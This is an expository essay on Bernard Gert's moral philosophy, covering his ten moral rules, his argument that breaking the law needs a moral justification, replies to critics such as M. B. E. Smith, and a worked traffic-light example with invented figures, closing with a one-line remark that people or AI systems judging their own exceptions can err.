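# "Obey the Law" as a Moral Rule: Bernard Gert's Test for Justified Lawbreaking and Its Use for AI Systems

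## Gert's moral system and the place of law in it

Bernard Gert (1934–2011) was an American moral philosopher who taught at Dartmouth College and also wrote on medical ethics and Thomas Hobbes. From *The Moral Rules* (1970) onward, he worked to describe the moral system that ordinary people already use and to show that rational people have good grounds to accept it.

"Obey the law" is one of ten rules in that system. Gert devoted an article to it, *"Obey the Law" as a Moral Rule*, which Byrd, Hruschka and Joerden (2003) published in their yearbook, the *Jahrbuch für Recht und Ethik*. He holds that breaking the law is prima facie immoral, meaning that it is wrong unless the lawbreaker has an adequate justification, and that lawbreakers sometimes have one. What counts as adequate depends on the rest of the system.

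Gert calls the system common morality. Thoughtful people use it, mostly without noticing, when they decide what to do and judge what others have done. Gert (1989), in *Morality versus Slogans*, compares it to grammar. Competent speakers follow the rules of their language and hear other people's mistakes, but few could write the rules down. The philosopher, like the grammarian, makes explicit what people already do. The theory can therefore be checked fairly directly. If the system as Gert describes it yields judgments that a rational person rejects on reflection, the description is wrong and he has to revise it, as he concedes in a passage of *Common Morality* (2004) reproduced on the website Tarot Hermeneutics.

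### The five harms

Gert's moral system rests on a list of five harms: death, pain, disability, loss of freedom and loss of pleasure. A harm, in Gert's sense, is something every rational person avoids unless they have an adequate reason not to. He offers no argument for the list and remarks that readers who understand it but still reject it might as well stop reading. He relies on the fact that people doing a cost-benefit analysis don't argue about whether pain is a cost.

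People agree on which things are bad, but they often disagree about which are worse. Some seriously ill people would rather die than go on in severe pain, while others put up with the pain to stay alive, and Gert counts both choices as rational. A good deal of politics comes from such disagreements.

Gert builds his idea of rationality on the same list. A person acts irrationally when they harm themselves without an adequate reason, and every other action is rational. A reason is a belief that the agent or someone else will avoid a harm or gain a good such as ability, freedom or pleasure. It is adequate if the harm avoided or the good gained makes up for the harm suffered. Stopping a bone cancer from spreading is clearly an adequate reason to have an arm amputated, but winning a 25-cent bet is not. For cases in between, the 2004 book sets a low standard. According to McMaster University's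 course notes, *Bernard Gert, Common Morality Part II, The Moral Theory*, a reason is adequate if a significant number of otherwise rational people believe it is.

On this definition, a person who dies to save a stranger may be acting rationally, and so may a thief who robs a stranger and comes to no harm by it. Rationality alone therefore does not make anyone behave morally. Gert argues instead that rational people would agree on which rules they want everyone to live under. Suppose they set aside religion, nationality and science and use only beliefs that all rational people share (Gert calls this the "blindfold of justice"). They still know that other people can harm them, that nobody wants to suffer harm, and that everybody makes mistakes. Anyone who refused to endorse rules against causing harm would look dangerous to the rest and so run a higher risk of being hurt.

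### The ten rules

Gert, in *How common morality relates to business and the professions*, words the rules as follows. The comments in brackets paraphrase his.

1. Do not kill. (Causing permanent unconsciousness counts as killing.)
2. Do not cause pain. (Anxiety and other mental pain count too.)
3. Do not disable. (The abilities may be physical, mental or those of the will.)
4. Do not deprive of freedom. (Taking away someone's resources or opportunities to act is a breach, and so is acting on a person who has not agreed to it.)
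5. Do not deprive of pleasure. (This covers the sources of pleasure as well.)
6. Do not deceive. (Lying is only one way of doing it.)
7. Keep your promises.
8. Do not cheat. (The model case is a player who breaks the rules of a game.)
9. Obey the law. (Gert treats this as equivalent to "Do not break the law".)
10. Do your duty. (Neglecting it is the breach.)

Rules 1 to 5 each directly forbid causing a different one of the five harms. Gert could have written a single rule, "Do not cause harm", but he thought it would give the false impression that all harms can be measured on one scale.

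Rules 6 to 10 prevent harm indirectly. A lie, a broken promise or an illegal act usually hurts somebody, but a particular one may hurt nobody. Harm always follows, however, when people in general stop keeping the rule. Because a single violation can be harmless, Gert finds that people who ask why they should be moral are mostly asking about these five rules. He considered merging them into "Do not violate trust" but decided against it, because nobody would know what the merged rule prohibited until someone listed deception, broken promises, cheating, lawbreaking and neglect of duty.

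All ten rules cover attempts to break them, so a lie that fools no one is still a violation. The rules are universal in that they apply to every rational person who is responsible for what they do, but they are not absolute, since each has exceptions. Gert thinks people often miss this distinction. The exceptions are universal too, so a justification that is good enough for one person is good enough for anyone else in the same situation.

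### Law and duty

Gert treats "Obey the law" and "Do your duty" as separate rules, the ninth and tenth, though people often combine them by speaking of a "duty to obey the law". By "duty" he means what a person's role in society requires, above all their job. A teacher, for example, has a duty to show up for class. Philosophers tend to use the word for anything a person morally ought to do. In Gert's usage, nobody has a duty to obey the law, just as nobody has a duty not to kill. Morality requires both of everyone, whatever their job, unless they have an adequate justification for doing otherwise.

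The difference shows when a company breaks the law. An ordinary employee who takes no part and keeps quiet has usually broken none of the ten rules, though speaking up would be morally good. On Gert's view, however, the company's lawyers cannot stay silent when it is clearly violating the law, because their profession gives them a duty to act against violations within their expertise. This duty falls under the tenth rule and goes beyond the ninth, which only forbids the employee and the lawyers to break the law themselves.

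An employer also cannot create a duty to do something that all informed, impartial, rational persons would find morally unacceptable, so a getaway driver has no duty to help bank robbers escape, even if they have paid for the service. Within this limit, a role can make acceptable what would otherwise be wrong. A prison officer who locks up a convicted offender deprives someone of freedom, which the fourth rule forbids, but the officer's duty helps justify it. Gert allows that an official can also have a duty to do something whose morality is disputed, such as carrying out a death sentence.

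### Rules and ideals

Common morality also contains what Gert calls moral ideals, such as "Prevent pain", "Relieve pain" and "Prevent disabilities". The rules prohibit causing harm, while the ideals encourage people to prevent or relieve it. A person can obey all ten rules at all times and toward everyone, even while asleep, but nobody can follow the ideals while asleep or relieve the pain of everyone who is suffering.

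Gert thinks a society may punish people for serious, unjustified breaches of the moral rules but should not punish them for neglecting the moral ideals, because almost everybody would be liable almost all of the time. In *The Usefulness of a Comprehensive Systematic Moral Theory*, Gert (2011) adds that rational people would not accept a system that required them to prevent harm wherever they could, because it would leave them no freedom to pursue their own projects.

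Moral ideals are encouraged rather than required, but they can be important enough to justify breaking a moral rule. For example, someone may break a promise to meet a friend at the movies if necessary to save a life, even though no other moral rule requires saving it. Since "Obey the law" is a moral rule like "Keep your promises", preventing harm can in principle justify breaking a law too.

In a review of *Common Morality*, Stratton-Lake (2005) objects to the view that morality only encourages helping. Most of us would say that someone who could help with little or no effort, and doesn't, has failed to do something morality requires. Gert could reply by drawing on a note to his essay on business and the professions, where he mentions duties that arise from special circumstances, such as being in a unique position to spare someone a serious harm without significant sacrifice. This would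 bring the easy rescue under the tenth rule and make it a requirement, but it stretches "duty" some way beyond jobs and social roles. It also leaves easy help optional when many people could give it or when it would prevent only a minor harm, and Stratton-Lake's intuition may apply to those cases too.

### A game without an umpire

Gert describes morality as a public system, and explains the term with games such as soccer and bridge. A public system meets two conditions. First, everyone it applies to understands it, so they know what it prohibits, requires, discourages, encourages and allows. Soccer players, for example, know the goal of the game and its rules, and know that the other players know them too. Second, it is not irrational for anyone in the system to let it guide their conduct and to have others judge them by it.

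Morality applies to all rational persons, unlike the rules of soccer, which apply only to people playing the game, and this limits how complicated morality can be. We hold high-school students responsible for what they do, so they must be able to understand morality. For Gert, if people need a philosophy class to follow a moral system, that alone refutes it.

He then distinguishes formal public systems from informal ones. A professional soccer match is formal because it has procedures for settling every dispute. A neighborhood game has the same goal and much the same rules, but no such procedures. Morality is also informal and has no referees or umpires. When a moral question has no single right answer and someone still has to decide, people improvise, perhaps by asking a friend for advice.

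Gert argues that because the rules are public, exceptions to them must be public too, and this is how he understands impartiality. Impartiality in this sense is a narrower demand than caring equally about everybody. A woman who gives all her charity money to heart research because her father died of a heart attack is not being partial in any way that matters morally. Impartiality is required when somebody wants to break a rule. A person who favors a certain breach when a friend does it to a stranger must also favor it when a stranger does it to a friend. People show impartiality by being willing for everyone to know that this kind of breach is allowed, which Gert calls publicly allowing it. Someone who breaks a rule without that willingness is acting arrogantly.

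Gert's test resembles Immanuel Kant's principle that one should act only on a maxim one could will to be a universal law, but is less demanding. Nobody can will that everyone act on the maxim "Never be the last to leave a party", since somebody has to be last, yet leaving early is not immoral. Gert's test allows it, because people would accept everyone knowing that they may act on this maxim.

An impartial rational person is someone who avoids harm unless there is adequate reason not to, and who judges breaches of the rules without regard to who gains or loses. Gert's test for a breach first describes the act using only its morally relevant features, which are the answers to ten set questions. It then compares what would happen if everyone knew that this kind of breach was allowed with what would happen if everyone knew that it was not. The breach is justified if an impartial rational person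 could accept everyone knowing that it is allowed.

### How law settles what morality leaves open

Impartial rational persons will not always agree. In 1989 Gert was inclined to attribute nearly all moral disagreement to disagreement about the facts, and reported that in seven years on a hospital ethics committee he had not seen a case with any other source. In the 2011 article he still considers disagreement about the facts the main source, but lists four ways in which people can differ even when they agree on all the facts.

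People may rank harms differently. They may disagree about whom the rules protect besides moral agents (people responsible for their actions), which leads to disputes about animals and fetuses. They may also disagree about what would happen if everyone knew that a certain kind of violation was allowed. Some think that if everyone knew they could lie to spare people's feelings, the loss of trust would do more harm than the hurt feelings those lies prevent, while others think the reverse. Finally, they may interpret a rule differently, disagreeing, for example, about whether dyeing one's hair is deception or whether taking a competent patient off a ventilator at the patient's request is killing.

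Gert uses speed limits to show how people can rank harms differently. Lowering a limit from 130 to 100 kilometers an hour certainly takes a small freedom from millions of people, and it probably reduces deaths and injuries. Two drivers can accept the same accident statistics and still disagree about whether the trade is worth it, without either making a moral mistake.

The disagreement has limits. No impartial rational person would publicly allow causing pain to others for fun, and most moral questions are as easy as that one. Gert (1998) claims that morality always provides a range of acceptable options for the hard ones, even when it does not single one out.

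A society still needs one speed limit for a road and some rule about abortion and the treatment of animals. People leave important social questions like these to the political and legal system. Gert says that legislators and courts resolve them "on a practical level" without resolving the moral question, and he takes the continuing argument over abortion as proof. A citizen can therefore accept that the law has settled what people may do and still think that legislators or courts chose the worse of two acceptable answers.

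Gert sees support for democracy in the fact that some moral questions have no unique correct answer. If they all had one, the best government would be an aristocracy of the most intelligent, or a philosopher-king. But if a majority votes to take some freedom away from a minority without justification, the vote does not make that acceptable. Voting is a morally acceptable way to choose only among options that were already acceptable.

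## Why breaking a law needs a moral justification

Gert begins his article in the yearbook of Byrd and colleagues by asking a theoretical question, why we have an obligation to obey the law, and a practical one, when we are justified in disobeying it. The theoretical question should come first, because an account of why people must obey should also show when they no longer have to. Gert thinks philosophers mostly start by deciding how much disobedience they want to allow and then look for a theory of obligation that allows that much.

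A theory chosen because it gives the desired answer about when people may break the law can't support that answer. Anyone who wants to allow more disobedience, or less, has no independent reason to accept the theory. Gert's example is the popular view that people must obey the law because they have consented to it.

### Hobbes and Locke on consent

Most people have never explicitly agreed to obey the law, so consent theorists argue that people agree implicitly by how they live. Gert sets aside the problems with that idea and looks only at the terms of the supposed agreement.

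Thomas Hobbes and John Locke both start from a state of nature, a condition without government, which people leave by consenting to obey one. Both hold that this consent lasts only as long as life under government is better than life without it. So the worse the state of nature is, the more a government can demand.

Hobbes describes the state of nature as so terrible that people would accept almost anything to escape it. They therefore agree to obey in everything, keeping only a right of self-defense, which they cannot give away. Hobbes allows disobedience only when obeying would bring death or serious injury. He accepts that a criminal sentenced to death has no obligation not to escape, and he points out that the way we guard condemned prisoners shows we don't think they have one.

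Locke wants to let people disobey whenever the law or the ruler burdens them unfairly. So he describes a state of nature that is not very bad, and people therefore have no reason to accept heavy burdens in exchange for leaving it.

Gert thinks it is too obvious how readers will choose between Hobbes and Locke. Those who want to allow almost no disobedience will side with Hobbes, and those who want to allow more will side with Locke. Gert finds Hobbes's account of the state of nature more plausible but would allow somewhat more disobedience than Hobbes does. This led him to think that the terms of consent and the limits of obedience are less closely connected than consent theorists claim.

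Gert also asks why consent should matter. Consent can explain a duty to obey the law only if people must do what they have consented to do, and that needs explaining too. Hobbes explains it by saying that breaking a promise is a kind of self-contradiction, but Gert takes Hobbes's attempt to explain it as a sign that it isn't self-evident. Consent also doesn't seem to be the source of every moral requirement. Killing a harmless stranger in a place with no government is surely wrong, whether or not anyone has consented to anything. If morality can prohibit killing without consent, perhaps it can prohibit lawbreaking without consent as well.

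Gert then stops using the word "obligation" because he thinks people have misused it so consistently that it makes clear discussion difficult. He asks instead why morality prohibits breaking the law and when breaking it is justified.

The new question also concerns a less demanding duty. Robert Paul Wolff, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* quotes, defined obedience as doing what someone tells you to do because they tell you to do it. Wolff thought that people who obey a state in this sense lose their autonomy, and he defended anarchism on that basis. Gert's rule doesn't require this kind of obedience, because "Obey the law" means only "Do not break the law". A driver whose old car can't reach the speed limit still follows the rule. People may also decide for themselves that a breach is justified, provided they would publicly allow breaches of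 that kind.

Gert's complaint about other philosophers partly applies to him too. He checks his description of common morality against the judgments of thoughtful people, including their judgments about when lawbreaking is acceptable. But he can't adjust the result as freely as Hobbes and Locke could, because the same test covers killing, lying and breaking promises. If he loosened it for lawbreaking, he would loosen it for those too.

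### From general disobedience to the single breach

Gert provides most of the materials for his positive argument in the essay on business and the professions. One can reconstruct it in seven steps:

1. All rational persons want to avoid the five harms unless they have an adequate reason not to.
2. When people in general break the law, somebody always suffers these harms, although a single breach may harm nobody.
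3. People overlook facts and favor themselves and their friends, so they often misjudge which of their own breaches are harmless.
4. Impartial rational persons would therefore not want everyone to know that people may break the law whenever they think it best. They would want a moral rule against breaking it.
5. Everyone has to be able to understand a moral rule, so this one must be simple and general: "Do not break the law." It covers every breach, including the harmless ones.
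6. Obeying sometimes does more harm than disobeying, so impartial rational persons would accept exceptions, but only of kinds that they would publicly allow.
7. Breaking the law is therefore immoral unless the lawbreaker has an adequate justification.

The conclusion only puts the burden of justification on the lawbreaker, who has done nothing wrong if the justification is good enough. It does not imply that harmless lawbreaking is a serious wrong or that it is hard to justify.

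The weak point is the move from step 2 to steps 4 and 5. Step 2 is about what happens when many people break the law, but the conclusion applies to each person who breaks it. Someone who knows that a particular breach will hurt nobody may reasonably ask why other people's breaches are relevant.

Under Gert's test, whether breaking a law is justified depends on what would happen if everyone *knew that it was allowed*. If everyone knew that they could break any law whenever they judged it harmless, many would do so, and some of them would judge badly. The more familiar objection, "What if everyone did that?", condemns too much, as Kant's principle does. For example, it would condemn eating food without producing any.

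The rule against cheating works in the same way. If a student cheats on an exam with a fixed pass mark and nobody finds out, no other candidate is worse off. Most people would still say that the student needs a justification, and anyone who agrees accepts that a harmless act can require one because of the rule it breaks.

Gert's argument depends on the harm that would follow if everyone knew they could cheat or break the law at their own discretion. A critic can object that the student chose to take the exam, whereas few citizens chose to live under their laws, but the harm would follow even if people were born into their legal system.

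### Smith's denial

In 1973, three years after *The Moral Rules*, the philosopher M. B. E. Smith published an influential attack on the idea that people have a general obligation to obey the law. He did not discuss Gert's argument. As MIT OpenCourseWare's *Smith, "Is There A Prima Facie Obligation to Obey the Law?"* presents it, Smith asks whether citizens have a prima facie obligation to do something just because the law demands it. He argues that they do not, though he accepts that people may sometimes have an obligation to obey a particular law on a particular occasion.

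He rejects all the usual grounds for such an obligation. Gratitude fails because we never asked for the benefits governments give us, and governments don't give them out of concern for our well-being. Even people who owe their parents gratitude need not do everything their parents tell them. Consent fails because most citizens never mean to promise obedience. Counting both voting and not voting as consent, as some theorists do, makes consent meaningless because nobody can withhold it.

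Smith gives more space to fairness, which John Rawls had proposed as a ground for the duty to obey the law. On this view, people who benefit from their fellow citizens' obedience owe them obedience in return. Smith replies that other citizens have no right to insist on my obedience when my disobedience does not affect their interests. He gives a similar reply to theories that appeal to a natural duty to support just institutions, which Kent Greenawalt examines in *The Natural Duty to Obey the Law*. Smith says that most single acts of disobedience do not threaten any institution.

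MIT OpenCourseWare notes that Smith seems to assume that treating people unfairly always harms them. This assumption is doubtful. A fishing boat that exceeds its quota may make no measurable difference to the fish stock, but its owner can profit this way only because other owners keep to their quotas. Many people would call that unfair even though the other owners lose nothing they could detect. If they are right, breaking a law can need a justification even when it does no harm, as Gert's argument requires.

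Smith also discusses arguments from consequences, which are closer to Gert's. He agrees that a society needs effective government and that effective government needs general obedience, but he points out that this does not show that every act of obedience does good. He also rejects the argument that we should obey the law because it would be disastrous if everyone broke it, since he thinks this misdescribes what the lawbreaker is doing. He thinks we should ask what would happen if people broke the law only when doing so had the best consequences, and that this would not be disastrous.

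Gert's third step suggests the reply that people would in practice break the law when they *thought* it would have the best consequences, and would often be mistaken. Smith anticipates this reply and thinks it exaggerates how hard it is to judge consequences. He adds that it shows, at most, that things might go best if people acted as if they had an obligation to obey.

Gert can accept that last point and use it. On his theory, moral rules are rules that impartial rational persons would want everyone to follow, knowing how fallible people are. If things go best when people treat lawbreaking as needing a justification, he has most of his argument that it does need one. In his 1998 book, *Morality: Its Nature and Justification*, he remarks that consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, would be the right system for people who knew everything, but there are no such people.

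A follower of Smith will object that a careful person must then justify a harmless act because of what careless people would do with the same permission. Gert's theory does imply this, and whether readers accept his argument largely depends on whether they can accept this implication. It would be hard to accept if the rule were absolute, but the rule only requires careful people to have a justification, and they will often have a good one.

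Under rule utilitarianism, as Smith discusses it, people in a society have a prima facie obligation to obey the law if general acceptance of the rule "Obey the law" would have better consequences than accepting some other rule, or none. Whether it would is a factual question that also matters to Gert. Smith doubts that it would, because he expects that most people would obey the law even without the rule. They want to do what is right on other grounds, and they fear punishment.

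That seems too optimistic for laws that people can easily break for profit, such as tax laws. People who saw nothing wrong with breaking the law might also protest when the state punished them for it. Smith himself later suggests rethinking the punishment of harmless illegal acts, and milder punishment would weaken the fear he relies on to keep people law-abiding.

### Is the requirement trivial?

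Smith also argues that even if there were an obligation to obey the law, it would be too weak to matter. He judges its strength by whether violating it alone is seriously wrong, and whether violating it makes an already wrong act seriously worse. He answers no to both, because running a stop sign on an empty road is at most a minor wrong, and a murder is hardly any worse for being illegal.

A great wrong makes a small one hard to notice, so the murder example doesn't show that breaking the law is morally trivial. Suppose a murderer had once promised the victim never to be violent. Breaking that promise makes little difference to how badly we think of him, but nobody would conclude that promises are trivial.

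The stop sign is a better example for Smith, but it shows only that *some* breaches are minor. Klosko (1990), in *The Moral Force of Political Obligations*, compares minor traffic violations with tax evasion. The United States government had a budget of hundreds of billions of dollars, so one person's failure to pay a few thousand would make no perceptible difference. The consequences are as slight as those of many traffic violations, yet people who learned of both would strongly condemn the evasion and probably ignore the traffic violation. Neither act would be wrong without a law against it, so the difference can't come from some other prohibition that the tax evader also broke.

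Klosko concludes that the obligation to obey is stronger for some laws than for others. John Finnis took the opposite view. He called the law "a seamless web" and argued that all laws bind strongly because all of them help to provide the benefits of the legal system. If he were right, the traffic violation should bother us much more than it does.

Promises vary in the same way. Klosko imagines that Bob has promised to look after Susan's young child while she is in the hospital having a baby. He does her only a slight wrong if he cancels early enough for her to make other arrangements easily, but a serious one if he cancels as she goes into labor. The promise is the same in both cases, and the consequences of breaking it determine how serious the wrong is.

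Klosko uses fairness among citizens to explain why some laws have more moral force than others. Gert's test offers another explanation. If everyone knew that people were allowed to skip their taxes whenever their share was too small to matter, the government would soon run short of money, because almost nobody's share is large enough to matter. Much less would go wrong if everyone knew that drivers were allowed to ignore a red light on a deserted road.

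Gert's ninth rule also covers much more than traffic violations, including stealing, which few people would call trivial. His list has no separate rule against theft because, as he explains in the 1998 book, some societies might not have private property, so such a rule would not apply to all rational persons. Where property does exist, the law normally forbids stealing, so "Obey the law" covers it.

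### Commands and reasons

Stratton-Lake describes Gert's first five rules as basic and the second five, which include "Obey the law", as derivative, though Gert doesn't use these terms. A reader might worry that a derivative rule has no moral force when breaking it causes no harm. Stratton-Lake doesn't pursue this worry, and instead objects to the form of all ten rules.

Gert states his moral rules as commands, and he has to supply a justification for them because it always makes sense to ask for a reason to obey a command. Stratton-Lake prefers the approach of W. D. Ross, a British philosopher of the early twentieth century. On Stratton-Lake's reading, each of Ross's principles of prima facie duty states that a certain fact, such as having made a promise, is a moral reason to act. Someone who accepts such a principle cannot sensibly ask for a reason to follow it, so the principle contains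 its own justification.

This may be an advantage for promises, because almost everyone agrees that having promised to do something is a reason to do it. It is less of an advantage for the law, because the corresponding principle would state that an act's being illegal is a moral reason not to do it, and Smith denies this. A follower of Ross who just asserted the principle would have no answer to him. Gert's command does not include a reason to obey the law, but he tries to provide one by pointing to the harm that general lawbreaking causes.

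Stratton-Lake allows that he may have missed Gert's purpose, which is to show that acting morally is never irrational, but he disagrees with that claim too. He thinks people act irrationally whenever they go against what they believe they ought to do. If so, someone who is convinced they ought to break a law but obeys it anyway acts irrationally, even when morality requires them to obey. Gert would call this irrational only if the person were harming themselves without an adequate reason.

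### What counts as a law

Gert comes close to defining law in *The Definition of Morality*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A legal system differs from morality in having explicit written rules, penalties, and officials who interpret the laws and apply the penalties. Laws vary widely between societies, and people often criticize them on moral grounds.

A law does not have to be just to fit this description. A tyrant's decree apparently qualifies if it is a written rule with a penalty and officials who enforce it. An order that the tyrant shouts on a whim probably does not qualify, so ignoring it would not break the ninth rule.

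Legal philosophers such as Joseph Raz (discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on legal obligation) give a good reason to identify laws without first asking whether they are just. They argue that people can benefit from an authority's decisions only if they can find out what it has decided without reopening the dispute it was meant to settle. If citizens had to agree on whether a tax was fair before they could tell whether it was law, passing a tax law would not settle their dispute about the tax.

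Some laws do not require anyone to do anything. A statute may state that a will must be signed, but a person who leaves a will unsigned hasn't broken the law, and the will is just invalid. Gert's ninth rule therefore concerns only laws that people can break.

Someone who breaks a law and pays the penalty has still broken the law. An English court held in 1984 that nobody can buy the right to disobey the law by paying a penalty or a license fee. On Gert's view, a company that treats fines as a business expense still needs a justification for its violations.

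If unjust laws count as laws, however, they are a problem for the second step of Gert's argument. Harm may always follow when people in general stop obeying the law as a whole, but it does not always follow when they stop obeying a particular law. People in the United States who ignored the laws requiring them to return fugitives from slavery prevented a great deal of suffering, and would have prevented more if everyone had joined them. The argument therefore supports a rule about the law in general, which covers a wicked law only because that law belongs to the system. People who break such a law still need a justification, according to Gert, but the harm the law does may provide it.

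## How the test works on an act of lawbreaking

Gert tests a breach of the law in the same two steps as a breach of any other moral rule. He first describes the breach, then estimates what would happen if everyone knew it was allowed.

### Describing the breach

A feature of an act is morally relevant if changing it could change whether some impartial rational person would publicly allow the act. Gert finds these features by asking ten questions, which appear in fuller form in *Common Morality*. Most of the lawbreaking examples below are not his.

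1. Which moral rule is the person breaking? For a lawbreaker the answer includes "Obey the law", but often other rules too. A burglar also takes the owner's possessions, which Gert counts as depriving someone of freedom. A pedestrian who crosses an empty street against the light breaks only the ninth rule.
2. Which harms does the breach cause, avoid or prevent? Gert includes how severe and how likely they are, how long they last and who suffers them. The merits of the particular law come in here, because Gert has no separate question about whether the law is a good one.
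3. What does the person toward whom the rule is being broken want and believe? An unlicensed barber's customer wants the haircut, while the buyer of a stolen car usually doesn't know that it is stolen. Some illegal acts, such as tax evasion, are not directed at anyone in particular, so this question has no clear answer.
4. Does the lawbreaker's relationship to that person sometimes include a duty to break moral rules toward them without their consent? Parents have this relationship to their children, and governments to their citizens. A parent who illegally keeps a child home from school therefore commits a different kind of breach from a stranger who does the same.
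5. Which goods does the breach promote? Hallgarth (2003), in *Bernard Gert's Theory of Moral Rules and American Professional Military Ethics*, thinks this normally matters only for governments and a few others, such as parents and teachers. It would then do little for someone who illegally copies software for a friend, a case on which Gert (1999), in *Common morality and computing*, finds that common morality gives a clear answer.
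6. Does the breach stop someone else from breaking a moral rule without a strong justification? A guest may take a drunk man's car keys against his will to stop him from endangering other people.
7. Is the breach a punishment for breaking a moral rule? A vigilante who smashes a thief's windows can say that it is. Unlike a court, however, the vigilante has no duty to punish anybody.
8. Is there a morally better alternative? The lawbreaker may be able to call an ambulance, apply for a permit or ask an official for an exemption.
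9. Is the person breaking the rule intentionally or only knowingly? Protesters who sit down in a road in order to be arrested intend to break the law. Someone speeding to a hospital knows that it is illegal but would be just as happy if the limit were higher.
10. Is it an emergency of a kind that people are unlikely to plan to be in? Nobody arranges a heart attack in order to drive through a red light.

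Two breaches are of the same kind if all ten questions have the same answers for both. Gert expected people working in applied ethics to find further features to add to the list. Hallgarth reports that the question about emergencies, for example, is missing from a 1992 article, and that Gert told him by email that serving on hospital ethics committees had led Gert to add it. Doctors at the scene of a disaster may first treat the patients who are most likely to survive. People can accept this because they don't plan their lives around disasters, but they would be much more anxious about going to a hospital if they knew doctors chose patients this way every day.

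Facts that do not answer one of the questions are irrelevant, including the lawbreaker's name, race and politics, and whether the person judging the breach likes the lawbreaker. If a desperately poor man may steal food for his family, so may anyone else in the same situation, and Hallgarth points out that a difference in race between the two thieves does not matter. A person's role, such as parent or judge, can matter, but only because of the duties that come with it.

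A decision can ignore every irrelevant fact and still be unfair because it also ignores a relevant one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Gert with the idea that an impartial choice is one that certain considerations do not influence. It gives the example of someone who tosses a coin to decide who gets an heirloom. The coin favors nobody, but the toss is wrong if the owner has already promised the heirloom to Phil. Gert therefore wants a description to include *all* the relevant features and no others.

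The list includes the beliefs of the person affected, but not those of the lawbreaker. A driver who speeds because he wrongly thinks his passenger is dying is not in an emergency. Hallgarth would treat this mistake as a possible excuse, which would reduce or remove the driver's blame without justifying the speeding.

### Comparing two worlds

Suppose that a person has described the breach correctly. Let *H* stand for the harm that this person expects in an imagined world, after allowing for any goods that people gain there. The person would publicly allow the breach if

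*H*(everyone knows that it is allowed) < *H*(everyone knows that it is not allowed).

The left side includes the harm done by people who misuse the permission, and the right side includes the harm people suffer because they or others obey the law when it would be better to break it. Stratton-Lake similarly summarizes the second step as a comparison of the outcomes of two states of general knowledge.

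The procedure is less exact than the inequality suggests. Since harms don't all fit on one scale, *H* is a ranking, and reasonable people can differ over it. In his 1998 book, Gert wrote of "determining" the consequences, but he later preferred "estimating" because there is no clear way to work out what would happen if everyone knew something. Hallgarth does not consider this a change of view, since Gert had never offered a mechanical way to settle moral questions.

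Because people can differ, Gert needs three verdicts:

- A breach is *strongly justified* if all informed impartial rational persons would publicly allow it.
- It is *weakly justified* if some of them would and others would not.
- It is *unjustified* if none of them would.

A breach is "weakly justified" when rational people disagree about whether to publicly allow it. The reasons for the breach may still be strong, the two sides of the inequality may be far from equal, and the people who disagree may each be quite sure of their answer. For example, Gert thinks every rational person would publicly allow causing a patient pain to save their life if the patient agrees, but not all of them would if the patient refuses.

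### Who may be punished

Gert allows punishment for serious unjustified breaches, but it is less obvious how to treat people whose breach is weakly justified, since some impartial rational persons would have allowed it.

Hallgarth says that the state may punish weakly justified breaches too. He quotes Gert's 1998 book on the attitude people should take toward the moral rules. Everyone is to obey a rule except when "a fully informed, impartial rational person can publicly allow violating it", and people are liable to punishment for a breach that such a person "cannot publicly allow". If this means that *no* such person can allow the breach, only unjustified breaches are punishable. If it means that *at least one* cannot, weakly justified breaches are punishable as well.

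Gert's seventh question supports Hallgarth's reading. Its full wording covers punishing someone who has broken a moral rule "unjustifiably" or "with a weak justification". Punishment deprives people of freedom or harms them in some other way, so it needs its own justification, and Gert evidently thinks a weakly justified breach can help provide one.

Hardly any law has everyone's support, and Hallgarth also makes the practical argument that a government could not function if it could punish only breaches that every impartial rational person condemned. Informed people disagree about taxes and speed limits, but the state still has to collect the taxes and enforce the limits. Hallgarth says he got several speeding tickets in rural Texas, where he thought the 55-mile-an-hour limit was "a dumb law", but he does not dispute that the police were entitled to write them.

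Someone can therefore be fairly punished for an act that is not morally unacceptable. This fits Gert's view that the law settles in practice what morality leaves open. The reasoning does not extend to strongly justified breaches, which the seventh question doesn't mention. If a court fines a driver for a breach that every impartial rational person would allow, the court is harming the driver and needs some other justification.

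### A red light and a trip to the hospital

Two traffic cases show how the comparison works. All the figures are invented.

Suppose everyone in a country knew that drivers were allowed to cross a junction on red when it looked empty, and a million drivers a week did so. If each saved 30 seconds, they would save about 8,333 hours a week in total. If one in 100,000 misjudged and hit another vehicle, there would be 10 crashes a week. Now suppose everyone knew that crossing on red was not allowed and, for simplicity, that nobody did it. There would be no crashes of this kind and no time saved.

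On these figures, the country gains 833 hours for every crash, half a minute at a time. Most people would probably reject that trade, but impartial rational people might not all reject it, just as they would not all choose the same speed limit. So far, the breach seems weakly justified.

However, the figures leave out the drivers who have a green light. They too would know that others may cross on red, and many would slow down at junctions to be safe. If five million of them lost six seconds each, the total loss of 8,333 hours would cancel the whole gain, while the 10 crashes would remain. Nobody would then have a reason to allow the breach, however highly they valued their time, and it would be unjustified. These drivers slow down because they know about the permission, not because of any single crossing at an empty junction, so an estimate based only on the crossings would miss this loss.

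Now suppose that 200 drivers a week cross on red to get someone to a hospital, and that 5% of these trips save a life that would have been lost if the driver had waited, or 10 lives a week. If these drivers are as careful as the others, they cause about one crash every ten years. Every impartial rational person would allow this, so the breach is strongly justified. Hallgarth also mentions breaking traffic laws for a heart-attack victim as an example of a moral ideal justifying the breach of a moral rule.

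But some people will think they have an emergency when they don't. Suppose there are 2,000 of them a week, ten for every real case. They save nobody but run just as many red lights per trip. People driving in a panic are also likely to misjudge more often than one time in 100,000. The table shows what happens if they do.

| Crossings that end in a crash | Crashes a week, real emergencies only | Crashes a week, mistaken drivers included | Lives saved a week |
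|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.002 | 0.022 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 22 | 10 |

The mistaken drivers change the verdict only in the bottom row. Without them, there are two crashes a week for every ten lives saved, which few people would think too many. With them, there are 22 crashes, though the 200 drivers with dying passengers have done nothing differently. If half of those crashes killed someone, 11 people would die for every 10 saved, and many others would be injured, so the breach would be unjustified. If only a few of the crashes were fatal, impartial rational persons could disagree, and the breach would be weakly justified.

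They might object that the other 2,000 drivers, who only think they are in an emergency, are committing a different kind of breach. They are right by Gert's questions, because a mistaken driver is not in an emergency. But a driver can act only on what he believes, so if everyone knew that people may cross on red in an emergency, people would cross whenever they *thought* they were in one. Gert observes that people with all the same information can disagree about whether something is an emergency. The mistaken drivers therefore count in the second step, even though the first step puts them in a different category. The same is true of any person or AI system that decides for itself when an exception applies and is sometimes wrong.

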